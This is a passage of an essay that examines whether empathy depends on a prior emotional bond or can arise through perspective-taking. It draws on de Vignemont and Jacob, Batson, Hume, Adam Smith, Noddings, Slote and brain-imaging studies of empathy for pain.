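# Whether empathy requires a prior emotional bond or can arise through perspective-taking

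## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Empathy is the general name for sharing, understanding or responding to another's feelings. People empathize most readily with those close to them, but also with strangers, characters in novels and animals they have never met, often after imagining what the other is going through. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to explain these facts. Some hold that nobody empathizes without already caring about the other, some trace the capacity to the tie between parent and child, and some think that taking another's perspective can be enough. Much of the disagreement is about words, because "empathy" covers several states of mind and "requires" can mean several things.

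In *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, the philosophers de Vignemont and Jacob (2012) describe a vaccination that helps distinguish the states. A nurse is vaccinating an infant, who screams as the needle goes into his shoulder. His mother is holding him, and his six-year-old sister is watching.

The sister tenses and shrinks, as if the needle were about to enter her own shoulder. This is emotional contagion, in which she catches something of her brother's pain without ascribing it to him. The mother, without bracing her own shoulder, feels something like what her son feels because he feels it, and she knows that the pain is his. This is affective sharing, and de Vignemont and Jacob reserve the word "empathy" for it. The nurse probably just feels sorry for the boy. Her feeling does not resemble pain, and it would be much the same if he were frightened instead of hurt. De Vignemont and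 Jacob call this sympathy, and they remark that a nurse who shared the pain might do her job less well. Many psychologists call the nurse's feeling empathic concern, meaning emotion felt for someone in need, such as compassion or tenderness, which need not match what that person feels.

Nobody in the room merely knows that the boy is in pain, so the paper adds a case of knowing what someone feels without sharing the feeling. Someone who has never had vertigo watches a companion on the edge of a cliff and correctly concludes that the companion is having an attack, but feels no vertigo themselves.

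The sister and the mother are the hardest of these cases to tell apart, since the same needle visibly upsets both. De Vignemont and Jacob distinguish them by asking what would make each of them wrong. The sister anticipates pain in her own shoulder a moment from now, and she is wrong if no needle arrives there. The mother is wrong only if her son is not in pain, regardless of which shoulder it was. They also cite physiological evidence. Pain has a sensory component (its location and intensity) and an affective one (its unpleasantness), and one can occur without the other. Avenanti and colleagues, whose experiments they discuss, found that people who watch a needle pierce someone's hand show inhibition in the muscles of their own hand, whether the experimenters asked them simply to watch or to concentrate on how unpleasant it was for the hand's owner. Most brain-imaging studies of people who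 witness pain, by contrast, found activity in the affective component and not in the sensory one. De Vignemont and Jacob grant that the studies' different techniques may explain some of this difference. Calling the muscle response "contagion" and the brain response "empathy" is their interpretation, though a reasonable one.

A bystander may find the screaming unbearable and want to leave the room. Psychologists call this reaction personal distress. The other's suffering causes it, but it is about oneself. In *These Things Called Empathy*, a chapter that first appeared in 2009, the psychologist Batson (2011) writes that someone in personal distress may well help, but with the final goal of ending their own discomfort, and may do nothing if walking away is easier. Altruistic motivation, by contrast, has the target's welfare as its final goal. The target is the person or animal toward whom one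 does or does not feel empathy. Batson cites a finding that illustrates the difference: parents at high risk of abusing a child more often report distress when they see an infant cry, while parents at low risk report sympathy and compassion.

In practice, these reactions occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry gives the example of a guest at the funeral of a friend's child. The guest may catch the general sadness, imagine how the child's close relatives feel, feel sorry for them, and also be distressed at having to attend when there are important things to deal with in the guest's own life. De Vignemont and Jacob think it unlikely that anyone can attend to their own pain and another's at the same instant, but a person can alternate quickly between them. A questionnaire filled in afterwards would record the mixture, which makes the reactions harder to measure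 separately than to define.

In the vaccination example, the reactions do not divide neatly by whether the person has a bond with the boy. His sister presumably loves him, yet her reaction is centred on her own body, while the nurse's is directed at him even though she may never have seen him before. But the only person who shares his pain in the full sense is also the person closest to him, and the example does not show whether a stranger holding him would have felt the same.

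### Two ways of imagining

Perspective-taking is imagining another's thoughts and feelings. In 1969 the psychologist Ezra Stotland distinguished two forms of it, which people still confuse. In the imagine-other form, one imagines how the other person feels, based on what they say and do and what one knows of their character. In the imagine-self form, one imagines how one would feel in their place.

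Imagining oneself in another person's situation can differ greatly from imagining how that person feels, as with an infant being vaccinated. An adult who imagines getting the injection imagines a prick that they know has a purpose and will soon be over. To imagine how the infant feels, the adult has to leave out that knowledge, because the infant doesn't have it.

Batson uses an example to show the risk in the imagine-self form. Over lunch, a friend tells you in tears that she is losing her job. You start to think how you would feel if you lost yours, you remember the talk of cuts at your own office, and soon you are anxious for yourself and a little relief has crept in that it was her. An exercise meant to bring you closer to her has moved your attention to yourself. Batson still thinks that when the other's situation is unfamiliar, asking how one would feel oneself may be the only way to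 begin to understand it. It becomes a problem when the two people differ, or when the situation was already clear.

Both forms of perspective-taking are acts of imagination rather than emotions, and experiments must test whether concern follows. Perspective-taking also differs from understanding what someone feels, which can happen in other ways. Often the other person says what they feel. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, a review of how researchers define the term, also list reading a face, remembering a similar occasion, and assuming that the other person feels the same as oneself.

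### Bond, valuing and understanding

Writers on empathy often say that it depends on "connection" or "caring", words that blur the differences between a bond, valuing and understanding. A bond is an emotional tie to a particular individual, built through shared history. Valuing is treating someone's welfare as mattering for its own sake, with or without a bond. Understanding here means knowing what someone else feels.

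A person can understand someone's feelings, have a bond with them, or value their welfare without doing either of the other two. For example, a man is selling his house after a bitter divorce. The buyer's agent sees how anxious he is to be done with it and lowers the offer. She understands his feelings, but she has no history with him and does not care how he fares. His former wife still has a bond with him after twenty years, and a glimpse of his handwriting can upset her for the day, but she no longer cares how he fares or has any sense of what he feels. Later, a car hits him, and a passer-by finds him unconscious and kneels beside him, anxious that he should live. She values his welfare although she has never met him and, if he is deeply unconscious, there are no feelings of his for her to understand.

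The agent and the passer-by resemble examples Batson gives in an exchange of comments under his National Humanities Center essay, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*. He mentions the chess player or negotiator who enters an opponent's mind in order to defeat them, and the concern people feel for an unconscious accident victim. The former wife is the most debatable of the three cases. Some readers will say that a tie with no care left in it is only what remains of a bond. The word can be used that way, but if a bond includes valuing by definition, any evidence that empathy needs valuing will look like evidence that it needs a bond, and the question will be settled before anyone has looked at empathy for strangers.

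In the same essay, Batson writes that everyday empathic concern seems to come from perceiving that someone else is in need and valuing that person's welfare. He does not list a bond as a condition. A bond could still be the most common reason why one person values another, and if he is right, this would explain why people feel so much more for their friends. But the bond would not be necessary, because people might come to value someone in some other way.

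### Where the word comes from

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith had only the word "sympathy". "Empathy" is a twentieth-century translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", a term from the theory of art. The German philosopher and psychologist Theodor Lipps used it to explain why people find objects beautiful. He thought they project into an object the inner experiences of movement and vitality they have while looking at it. He then extended the idea to other minds. He thought that when we see an angry face, we have an unnoticed tendency to imitate it, and that this is how we come to see the anger in it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, Lipps was also translating Hume's *Treatise* into German during these years, so he was working with both the older English discussion of sympathy and the newer German one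 of *Einfühlung*.

The psychologist Edward Titchener usually gets the credit for the English word "empathy", most often with the date 1909, although de Vignemont and Jacob give 1907. Lanzoni (2012), in *Empathy in Translation*, shows that James Ward at Cambridge offered the same translation in the same decade. In Titchener's laboratory, she writes, the word meant projecting imagined bodily movements, and the feelings that go with them, into an object, rather than understanding other minds. In this sense, one could have empathy with a dead tree on a hillside, so the question of a prior bond hardly arises.

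The word has since spread. Batson counts eight uses:

- knowing what another thinks and feels
- adopting another's posture, or matching their neural responses
- coming to feel as another feels
- projecting oneself into another's situation, as Lipps described
- imagining how another thinks and feels
- imagining how one would think and feel in the other's place
- feeling distress at another's suffering
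- feeling for another who is suffering

He regards these as separate states. Each can occur by itself, and some researchers give it a different name. One author may use "empathy" for a state that another calls "sympathy", and he finds no historical or logical reason to prefer either usage. Cuff and colleagues, who collected 43 definitions, point out that this variety makes studies "of empathy" hard to compare until one works out what each of them measured.

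Batson sees two separate questions behind the variety: how people know what others think and feel, and what leads them to respond with care to another's suffering. Philosophers divide in a similar way. Matravers (2017), in *Recent Work in the Philosophy of Empathy*, describes one debate about working out what others are thinking and another about feeling what they feel, and doubts that the two have much in common. He quotes a definition from each. Karsten Stueber defines empathy as inner imitation for the purpose of gaining knowledge of other minds. Heidi Maibom defines it as feeling an emotion for someone as a result of believing or perceiving that they feel it, or of imagining being in their situation. A con artist could be skilled at empathy in Stueber's sense without feeling any in Maibom's.

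In the comments under Batson's essay, the primatologist Frans de Waal argued that empathy makes another's situation partly one's own. Batson replied that they were probably discussing different phenomena, since de Waal meant feeling as another feels, whereas he meant feeling for another. Distinguishing these meanings revealed a disagreement about how minds work. On Batson's reading, de Waal's theory makes feeling-as a necessary foundation for feeling-for. Batson doubts this, because people feel concern for an accident victim who feels nothing.

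### Four ways of requiring a bond

"Requires" is also ambiguous. Someone who says that empathy requires a bond may be making any of four claims, which do not all concern the same bond.

| Sense of "requires" | Whose bond, and with whom | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| By definition | The empathizer's, with the target | Clear cases that competent speakers call empathy although no bond exists |
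| As the immediate cause of an episode | The empathizer's, with the target | An episode of empathy toward a stranger |
| In the development of the person | A child's, with those who bring the child up | People who grew up without such bonds and empathize normally |
| In the evolution of the capacity | Ancestral parents', with their young | Good evidence that the capacity arose independently of parental care |

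The answer can be "no" in one row and "yes" in another. Children learn to talk from the people who look after them, but nobody needs a tie to a stranger to ask the way to the station. Empathy could likewise depend on much earlier bonds with other people without requiring a bond with its target. It could also have evolved from such bonds without requiring one in each case. Batson thinks that concern for strangers probably derives from human parental care, but that people can feel it for anyone whose welfare they value, including members of other species. He therefore answers "yes" in the last row and "no" in the second.

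The rows are not fully independent. If empathy were defined to include a bond with the target, every episode of empathy would necessarily involve one. But people would still feel whatever they now feel for strangers, and we would only need a new name for it.

Saying that empathy requires a bond is also different from saying that a bond strengthens it. If people felt twice as much empathy for a friend as for a stranger in the same trouble, this would show that a bond strengthens empathy. It would also count against the claim that a bond is necessary, because people would still feel some empathy for the stranger. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, however many cases support it.

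Emotional contagion and plain knowledge of what another feels both provide clear counterexamples to the immediate-cause claim. Fear spreads through crowds of strangers, and the buyer's agent reads the seller well without any bond between them. The serious dispute is about affective sharing and empathic concern. The nurse seems to be a counterexample here too, if she is sorry for an infant she has just met. A defender of bonds could reply that she must already care about the infant's welfare, or she would feel nothing. They could also reply that she can feel for him only because somebody once looked after her. Either may be true, but neither shows that she has a bond with the infant, because the first reply appeals to what she values and the second to a bond from her own childhood.

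## Closeness and imagination in Hume, Smith and the ethics of care

The nurse in the vaccination example had the infant in front of her, but anyone who thinks that empathy does not require a bond also has to explain empathy for people we never meet. Suppose a woman in Leeds reads a newspaper article about a farmer on the other side of the world who has lost his house in a flood and is still looking for his daughter. She has never seen him, knows nobody in his country and will probably never hear of him again. Philosophers have disagreed about how she could feel anything for him, and about why she would feel more for a friend.

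### How an idea becomes a feeling

In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume starts from the view that the mind contains impressions, which include sensations and emotions, and ideas, which are copies of impressions. He holds that the two differ only in force and liveliness, so an idea that becomes lively enough turns into an impression. He thinks this is how one person comes to feel another's grief.

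We first notice signs of grief in someone's face or talk, and these give us an idea of it. At this stage we think of the grief as the other person's, as we might think of any other fact about them. But we are also constantly aware of ourselves in an extremely lively way, and anything we think of as related to ourselves gains some of that liveliness. The closer the relation, the more liveliness the imagination carries over to our idea of the other person's grief, and if the idea becomes lively enough, it turns into grief that we feel ourselves.

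Hume names several relations that can enliven our idea of another person's feelings. One is resemblance. All human beings are alike in the general structure of their bodies and minds, so nobody is wholly unrelated to us, and a shared language, country or character adds to the effect. Contiguity, or nearness, is another, and blood relationship and acquaintance also contribute. Only acquaintance comes close to being a bond, since blood relatives may never have met. For Hume, relations matter only because they enliven the idea, so any relation that does this is enough. This is what he means when he writes that "relations are requisite to sympathy, not absolutely consider'd as relations".

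Hume's example is a man of good family who has become poor and prefers to do menial work among strangers. At home, the people who look down on him are both his relatives and his neighbours, and their contempt hurts. Abroad, his new neighbours show him little respect and his relatives are far away. He feels contempt from both groups, but the two do not combine, so he is less troubled. Hume concludes that kinship and nearness make separate contributions. Because the example concerns other people's scorn for oneself, it supports his mechanism in general more than any claim about feeling for those who suffer.

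In *Of compassion*, Hume defines pity as concern for the misery of others that does not arise from friendship, and says that we pity even strangers to whom we are otherwise indifferent. He compares this to the theatre, where spectators go through a character's grief and terror in turn.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds at least four meanings of "sympathy" in Hume's work, including emotional contagion, the power of suggestion and benevolence. His remark that a cheerful face makes him cheerful sounds like contagion. His full mechanism of sympathy, in which we first attribute a feeling such as grief to someone else, is affective sharing.

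Sharing another person's pain is unpleasant, so it might make us dislike the sufferer as easily as wish them well. In a later part of the *Treatise*, Hume accepts that it sometimes causes dislike. When sympathy is weak, we share only the person's present pain, and our uneasiness turns into contempt. When it is strong, it extends to their whole situation, including their future and whatever good might still come to them, and we then want that good for them. He thinks this is why people look down on moderate poverty but pity a beggar in great misery, and why a barren country seems merely ugly while a city in ashes makes us wish its inhabitants well. Sympathy can also be too strong to produce goodwill. Someone who watches a man being broken on the rack feels only horror, which is close to personal distress.

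The strength of sympathy matters in the farmer's case because the reader resembles him only as one human being resembles another. Hume says that the feelings of people far away have little influence on us, and that pity depends a great deal on being near the sufferer and even on seeing him. A short paragraph about the flood might leave the reader with a faint unease or, if Hume is right about weak sympathy, even a slight distaste for a country where such things happen.

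Hume thought a vivid description could move us where a plainer one would not. A beggar moves us, he says, when his misery is very great or when someone paints it "in very lively colours". Hume makes a similar point in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he compares the virtue of remote people to a fixed star, which gives no light or heat that we can feel. Acquaintance with them brings their virtue nearer, and so can an eloquent account. He is writing there about admiration rather than pity, but it is hard to see why a good description could replace acquaintance for one and not the other.

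Some commentators, among them Nicholas Capaldi and Terence Penelhum, instead think Hume confined benevolence to family, friends and perhaps fellow citizens. He did deny that there is any love of mankind "merely as such", and he wrote that people's generosity seldom extends beyond their friends and family or, at most, their own country. Vitz (2002), in *Hume and the Limits of Benevolence*, replies that these passages limit how strongly we feel, not whom we can feel for. On his reading, the first passage denies only that being human is enough to cause love. A stranger can still be the object of benevolence if something else, such as his misery, causes it. In the second passage, the word "seldom" leaves room for exceptions.

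Vitz relies on two of Hume's examples. In the first, a stranger is asleep in a field and horses are about to trample him, and Hume says he would run to help. The man feels nothing yet, so Hume can share only the future pain he imagines. This example is very hard to fit into the narrower reading. In the second, two merchants on different sides of the world become partners and come to love each other because they now gain and lose together. This example supports Vitz less, since a partnership is already a kind of tie.

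### Correcting for distance

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume raises an objection to his own account of moral approval. If approval comes from sympathy, and sympathy fades with distance, then we ought to admire a good person less the further away they live. Yet he observes that people in England approve of the same qualities in China as at home.

Hume answers that our positions are always changing. Someone far away today may be a close acquaintance next year, and people who judged only from their own positions could hardly hold a conversation. So we adopt "steady and general points of view". To judge someone's character, we sympathize with the people who have dealings with that person, whether or not we have any connection with them. Hume compares this with beauty. A face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says that it has become less beautiful.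 In the same way, we may be fonder of a hard-working servant than of Marcus Brutus without thinking the servant the better man.

Suppose the farmer's house was swept away because an official had stolen the money for a dam. The reader in Leeds can blame this official as severely as she would blame one who had robbed her own city, by considering what he did to people like the farmer. This perspective-taking needs no bond, but it corrects her verdict and may leave her feelings unchanged. Hume concedes that we correct our sentiments, "or at least" our language where the sentiments are stubborn, and that people seldom heartily love what is far from them.

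The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between sympathy, which brings people closer together, and impartiality, which requires an observer to keep some distance. The tension is real but smaller than it looks, because Hume's impartial judge still sympathizes with the people the official affected, rather than with the judge's own friends.

### Changing places with the sufferer

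Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gives the imagination a larger role. Even if our own brother is on the rack, he says, we can never learn through our senses what he suffers as long as we are comfortable ourselves. We can form an idea of it only by imagining what we would feel in his situation. We enter, as it were, into his body and come to feel something like his pain, though weaker.

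Smith's example of a brother is well chosen because it shows how little the bond does by itself. Love may make us readier to imagine what a brother is going through, but it does not let us feel it directly. If we can share even a brother's feelings only through imagination, there is no obvious reason why we could not share a stranger's in the same way. Most of Smith's other examples are strangers. People watching a dancer on a slack rope twist and balance their own bodies, though some of this may be only emotional contagion or bodily imitation, like the sister's flinch in the vaccination example. The heroes of tragedy and romance are stronger examples, because we can know their troubles only by following the story.

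Smith also thinks that knowing someone's circumstances matters more than seeing their emotion. Until we learn what provoked a furious man, we do not share his anger and are more likely to side with the people he is shouting at. When we hear someone wailing, we first ask what has happened, and our fellow-feeling is slight until we know. A newspaper reader who cannot see the farmer's face still knows about the flood and the missing girl, so not seeing him is less of an obstacle to sympathy for Smith than for Hume.

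The difference between Hume and Smith should not be exaggerated. Like Smith, Hume allows that sympathy can begin from the causes of a feeling. He says that seeing the instruments laid out for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before anyone had touched the patient.

If the situation is what moves us, we may feel something that the other person does not. Smith says that we blush for someone who is too rude to be embarrassed. We are anguished to see a person who has lost his reason, even if he laughs and sings. A mother who hears her sick baby moan fears what may follow, while the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. We even pity the dead for lying in a cold grave. Hume had noticed similar cases, such as the captive infant prince whom historians pity all the more because he does not know his danger. He thought that the imagination passes by habit from a misfortune to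 the feeling that usually goes with it, even when the person does not have that feeling. Smith thought that we put ourselves in the other person's place but keep our own understanding.

None of these cases is affective sharing, because the other person has no matching feeling to share. They show that imagining ourselves in another person's place can make us feel emotion on their behalf without giving us an accurate picture of their mind. The reader will still grieve for the farmer even if he found his daughter an hour after the newspaper went to press.

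So far this is imagining oneself in the other's position, but towards the end of the book Smith describes something different. When he condoles with a man who has lost his only son, he considers what he would suffer if he really were that man, not what he would suffer, with his own character and profession, if he had a son who died. This is how a man can sympathize with a woman in childbirth, though he could never have her pains in his own person. This account is much closer to the imagine-other form, and it is hard to reconcile completely with the passage about the rack. To sympathize in this way, the reader would also need to know something about farmers in that country.

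### Affection as a habit, and the earthquake in China

People feel more for their families, and Smith explains why in a part of the book he added for the sixth edition of 1790. He writes that affection is nothing but "habitual sympathy". People who live together share one another's pleasures and troubles every day, and their sympathy becomes more exact as they learn how events are likely to affect the rest of the household. Affection is this habit and the concern that follows from it. Brothers who grow up apart therefore feel less for each other, and Smith suspects that the "force of blood" that draws long-lost relatives together exists only in plays and romances. But colleagues who work together for years often come to feel like brothers.

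If Smith is right that affection is habitual sympathy, a bond grows out of many occasions of sympathy, so the first of them cannot have depended on it. Hume also suggests in passing that part of our kindness towards relatives and acquaintances may come from the habit of entering deeply into their feelings. The theory is plausible for friends, colleagues and adopted children, but it fits newborns badly, because many parents love a baby before they have had time to form any habit.

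Smith's passage about an earthquake in China seems to give the strongest support to the view that empathy requires a prior bond. Smith asks how a humane European with no connection to China would react to news that an earthquake had swallowed up the whole empire. The man would express his sorrow, make some melancholy remarks about the uncertainty of life, perhaps wonder about the effect on trade, and then return to his business. He would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people, provided he had never seen them.

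Smith then asks whether the same man would sacrifice all those lives to keep his finger, and he thinks hardly anyone would. He attributes this restraint to conscience, the judgement of an imagined impartial spectator on the man's conduct, because he thinks benevolence is too feeble to produce it. Like Hume, Smith relies on an impartial standpoint where he does not expect feeling to be enough.

It is less clear why the European feels so little. He has no tie to China, but he also never tries to imagine any particular person there. Smith changes both at once, so the example doesn't show which one matters. His theory suggests the second, because he holds that the strength of a sympathetic emotion depends on how vividly we conceive of the suffering. A reader who dwells on one farmer searching for one girl is imagining a particular person, which the European never did.

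Smith does not much blame the European, either. He thinks we owe good wishes to people we can neither help nor harm, but have no duty to be anxious about them, and that nature wisely arranged things this way. Two centuries later, some philosophers defended a similar limit more fully.

### Noddings on attention and distance

The ethics of care is an approach to moral philosophy that took shape in the 1980s. Its founders drew on women's experience of raising children, teaching and nursing, and began from relationships rather than general principles. In *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Slote, Noddings and colleagues (2010) discuss what part empathy should play in this approach. Nel Noddings, whose *Caring* (1984) was one of the first books in the field, uses the symposium to restate how caring works.

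For Nel Noddings, caring usually starts with receptive attention, which means listening to someone without a purpose of one's own. She used to call this "engrossment", a word that also covered the feeling that comes with such attention, but she dropped it because readers took it to mean infatuation. As we listen, we begin to understand what the other person is going through, and we feel something too. Then comes what she calls motivational displacement, in which we put our own projects aside for a while and direct our energy to what the other person needs. Finally we act, and the caring is complete only if the other person responds in some way, as when a baby settles in someone's arms.

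We may feel for someone before we attend to them, as when they are badly hurt in front of us. Attention also doesn't always lead to feeling. Noddings gives the example of a violent criminal who shows no remorse and says his victim deserved it. She says we are unlikely to feel with him but can remain "prepared to care" if he later expresses pain or fear.

Bonds matter at the start of this process. We are ready to empathize with family, and with people we think of as like ourselves, before anyone has spoken. With others we may have to make an effort, which she calls ethical caring, and act as we would if the caring came naturally. She borrows an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which deliberate attention partly takes the place of affection: a woman who dislikes her daughter-in-law suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy and resolves to look again.

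The farmer is a harder case for Noddings. In *Caring* she argued that she was not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete that caring without abandoning people to whom she already had obligations. Her position in 2010 is gentler but similar. She says that she feels very bad about people suffering in distant countries, but that she cannot answer every appeal from charities and other organizations, and that helping one more person means neglecting the next. She calls any attempt at motivational displacement in such a case hopeless, and recommends distinguishing what individuals must do from what we must do collectively.

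In her account, the reader can attend to the farmer's story and feel for him, but has trouble when she tries to help him. So even a philosopher who puts relationships at the centre of ethics does not require a bond for empathy, though she does require a response from the other for caring to be complete. Some of the reader's difficulty has little to do with distance. A doctor in an overcrowded local hospital also has more patients in need than she can help, even though all of them can respond to her.

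### Slote on partiality, and what still divides them

Michael Slote gives empathy a larger role. He uses the word for affective sharing, as in "I feel your pain". In *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* (2010), he adds that sympathy and altruism in general require the development of empathy in this sense. Batson's case of the unconscious accident victim is a difficulty for this view too.

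He also thinks that empathy can extend well beyond the people we know. Parents can encourage it by pointing out to a child that she has hurt another child, so that she feels bad about it and over time becomes more reluctant to hurt anyone. Psychologists call this induction. He says that empathy doesn't depend on seeing the other person either, since a blind person can feel the pain of a fictional character whom a book describes vividly. By the same reasoning, the reader in Leeds can feel the farmer's pain.

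She will still probably feel less than if she saw him, and Slote takes this difference as a moral guide. His standard for right and wrong is what someone with fully developed empathic concern would do. Such a person responds more strongly to distress they perceive than to distress they only know about, so ignoring someone in trouble in front of us is worse, other things being equal. Slote applies the same reasoning to time, arguing that we should rescue miners who are trapped now rather than buy safety equipment that would save more lives later, unless it would save enormously more. But he does not think partiality excuses complete indifference. In his view, a member of the Mafia who loves his children but feels nothing for strangers has incomplete empathy.

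Another contributor, John Cottingham, wonders how feelings that somebody else has, or could have, can have authority over me. Slote answers that empathy is part of our understanding of moral terms. He compares a person without empathy to a blind person, who cannot fully grasp claims about red, though the claims are true whether or not that person grasps them.

That reply leaves a difficulty about the word "fully". If induction can extend a child's empathy from her family to strangers, why would full development stop while the unseen still count for less? Slote says that fully developed concern matches our considered moral judgements. But if we use those judgements to decide how much partiality a fully empathic person keeps, then our idea of empathy is based on them rather than the reverse. Hume recognised the same differences in feeling, but thought we had to correct for them when judging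 character.

In their 2010 exchange, Slote finds that he and Noddings agree more on substance than on vocabulary. Noddings thinks he has perhaps packed too much into the word "empathy". She also makes a point he had missed, that induction works when the child loves or admires the adult but may produce only sulking when the child dislikes or does not know the adult. She concludes, "Attachment may be a foundation for the learning of empathy", and Slote agrees completely. This claim is about how empathy develops, and the attachment is to the adult who teaches, not to the child who got hurt.

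Noddings and Slote differ more over attention. Noddings wants us to see the other person in the best possible light. Slote accepts this as a cure for prejudice, as in Murdoch's example of the mother-in-law. But he notes that people are slow to believe ill of those they love, so love and objectivity can conflict. He also thinks Noddings's remarks about distance are really about what we can perceive.

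Slote and Noddings agree less on this last point than he suggests. Suppose the reader finds live video of the farmer searching the mud. She now sees his distress, so on Slote's view it becomes worse for her to do nothing. For Noddings little has changed, because the farmer does not know that the reader exists and cannot respond to her. Suppose instead that the reader never sees him but writes to him through an aid agency, and he writes back. His reply is the response Noddings asks for, although the reader still does not see his distress. If they kept writing for a year they would also have a bond, but she would have written the first letter without one.

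## Whether caring about someone is part of the definition of empathy

The reader in Leeds may well have cared what became of the farmer before she wrote to him. De Vignemont and Jacob would say that she must have cared if she empathized with him, because they make caring part of the definition of empathy. By empathy they mean sharing another person's feelings, so they are claiming that nobody shares the feelings of a person whose feelings do not matter to them. If this were true, and people also cared only about those with whom they had a history, empathy would require a bond.

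### Five conditions

De Vignemont and Jacob's definition has five parts:

- Affectivity: the empathizer is in some affective state, such as an emotion or a pain.
- Similarity: this state resembles the target's state in some relevant way.
- Causal path: the target's state causes the empathizer's state. Two passengers whom the same explosion frightens do not empathize with each other, because neither one's fear causes the other's.
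- Ascription: the empathizer is aware of the target's state.
- Caring: "X must care about Y's affective life", where X is the empathizer and Y the target.

De Vignemont and Jacob then tighten the ascription condition. Suppose a man catches his flatmate's anxiety without noticing where it came from, and a neighbour tells him that she is anxious. He now meets the first four conditions, but they deny that he empathizes with her, because he learned of her anxiety from the neighbour and his own anxiety played no part in his finding out. They think he would still not be empathizing even if a psychoanalyst explained to him that her anxiety had caused his. Their revised condition is that being in the state must itself make the empathizer aware that the target's state caused it.

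The table below follows theirs. It compares empathy with emotional contagion, sympathy (their word for feeling sorry for someone) and mindreading (philosophers' term for working out what someone thinks or feels). A "no" means the state can occur without meeting the condition.

| Condition | Mindreading | Contagion | Sympathy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectivity | no | yes | yes | yes |
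| Similarity | no | yes | no | yes |
| Causal path | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ascription, first version | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ascription, revised version | no | no | no | yes |
| Caring | no | no | yes | yes |

These four states would still differ from one another without the caring condition, and the revised ascription condition already separates empathy from the other three. The caring condition rules out empathy in a person who shares someone's pain and knows whose pain it is but does not care. De Vignemont and Jacob therefore need either evidence that no such person exists or a reason not to call that person's state empathy.

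"Care about" is also ambiguous, because it could mean taking an interest in someone's affective life or valuing it. A torturer takes a close interest in his victim's affective life, so he would meet the condition if interest were enough. De Vignemont and Jacob evidently mean more than interest, and seem to mean valuing, since they introduce the condition by remarking that an egotist's stance hardly fits with empathy or sympathy.

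### The argument from brain scans

Their main argument is that empathy is not the default response to another's pain, where the default is the response people have unless something prevents it. They rely on brain-imaging experiments, many of which are based on one that Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2004) describe in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*.

According to HealthDay, sixteen couples took part in the experiment. Each woman lay in the scanner while her partner sat beside it, and both had electrodes on their right hands that could deliver a short painful stimulus. A signal showed her when he was about to be hurt. Two brain regions, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, became active both when she felt pain and when the signal meant pain for him. Both regions are involved in the affective component of pain, while regions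 involved in the sensory component responded only to her own pain. Women with higher empathy scores showed more activity in the two shared regions. But every woman was watching a man she loved, so the experiment could not show whether love made any difference.

Two years later, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, did vary the attitude. Men and women played an economic game with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters, one of whom played fairly and one of whom did not. The experimenters then scanned the volunteers' brains while these two players were in pain. Both sexes showed activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex when the fair player was in pain. In the men, this activity was significantly weaker when the unfair player was in pain, and regions associated with reward became more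 active, especially in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge. The women's responses to the two players did not differ significantly.

De Vignemont and Jacob think that a person shares another's pain by imagining it, using their own pain system without any injury to set it off. They conclude that someone indifferent or hostile to the sufferer may never begin to imagine the pain.

Jacob's later paper, *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences* (2015), also uses caring to explain why anyone shares another person's pain, given that sharing it is unpleasant and one can know that someone is in pain without doing so. Jacob suggests that people who do not care simply judge that the other person is in pain, while people who care reach that judgement by sharing the pain. This would explain why caring people put up with the unpleasantness, but it would not follow that uncaring people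 always avoid it, since people have many unpleasant experiences that bring them no benefit.

### Lack of caring, or hostility

The men in the fairness experiment may have responded less to the cheat because they did not care about him, or because their hostility inhibited a default response. Someone indifferent to the sufferer should respond if the second explanation is right, but not if caring is necessary. Singer and colleagues compared responses to a fair player and an unfair one, so they tested liking against dislike but did not test indifference.

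De Vignemont and Jacob's account of the imagining fits the inhibited default rather well. They compare the imagining to tapping one's foot to music, which people seldom decide to start but can stop if asked. By that comparison, sharing pain would begin by itself, and a grudge would be one of the things that can stop it.

The philosopher Joel Smith, who rejects the caring condition, adds that the women's responses to the players did not differ significantly, although the condition should apply to everyone. One could reply that the women still cared about the cheat, but nobody has shown this independently. The result for women is also uncertain. In a press release on Newswise, one of the researchers said that larger studies would have to confirm the sex difference, because an experiment with a physical threat might have favoured men.

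Joel Smith also asks why anyone should single out caring when so many other things change the response. Doctors who practise acupuncture respond less than other people when they see needles inserted. Volunteers also respond less when they believe that the pain comes from a useful treatment or that the injured part is under anaesthetic, though the anaesthetic result is unsurprising because there is no pain to share. *What Are You Feeling?* (Lamm, Nusbaum and colleagues, 2007) treats attention and the way a person appraises the situation as separate influences on the response. All of these things can change the response while the observer cares just as much. Jacob even allows that caring might require overriding empathy when the pain is a necessary step towards recovery. A father holding his daughter still for stitches might try not to feel what she feels because he cares about her.

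Jacob concedes that the findings do not rule out an inhibited default. His reply depends on an experiment reported in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?* (Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety, 2010). The experimenters scanned 24 volunteers and analysed the data from 23. The volunteers saw photographs of a needle piercing a hand or arm, or of a cotton swab touching one. According to the cover story, some of the hands belonged to patients with a rare neurological disease, for whom a soft touch was painful and an injection was not. Others belonged to patients with tinnitus, who felt both normally. The experimenters told the volunteers to imagine vividly what each patient felt, and on half the trials asked them either to rate the patient's pain or to judge whether a facial expression matched it.

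When the volunteers believed that the swab was hurting a neurological patient, their insula and cingulate cortex were active, as they were for an ordinary patient in pain. Jacob argues that this is hard to reconcile with a default response that only mirrors what would hurt the observer, because volunteers responding that way would have reacted to the needle.

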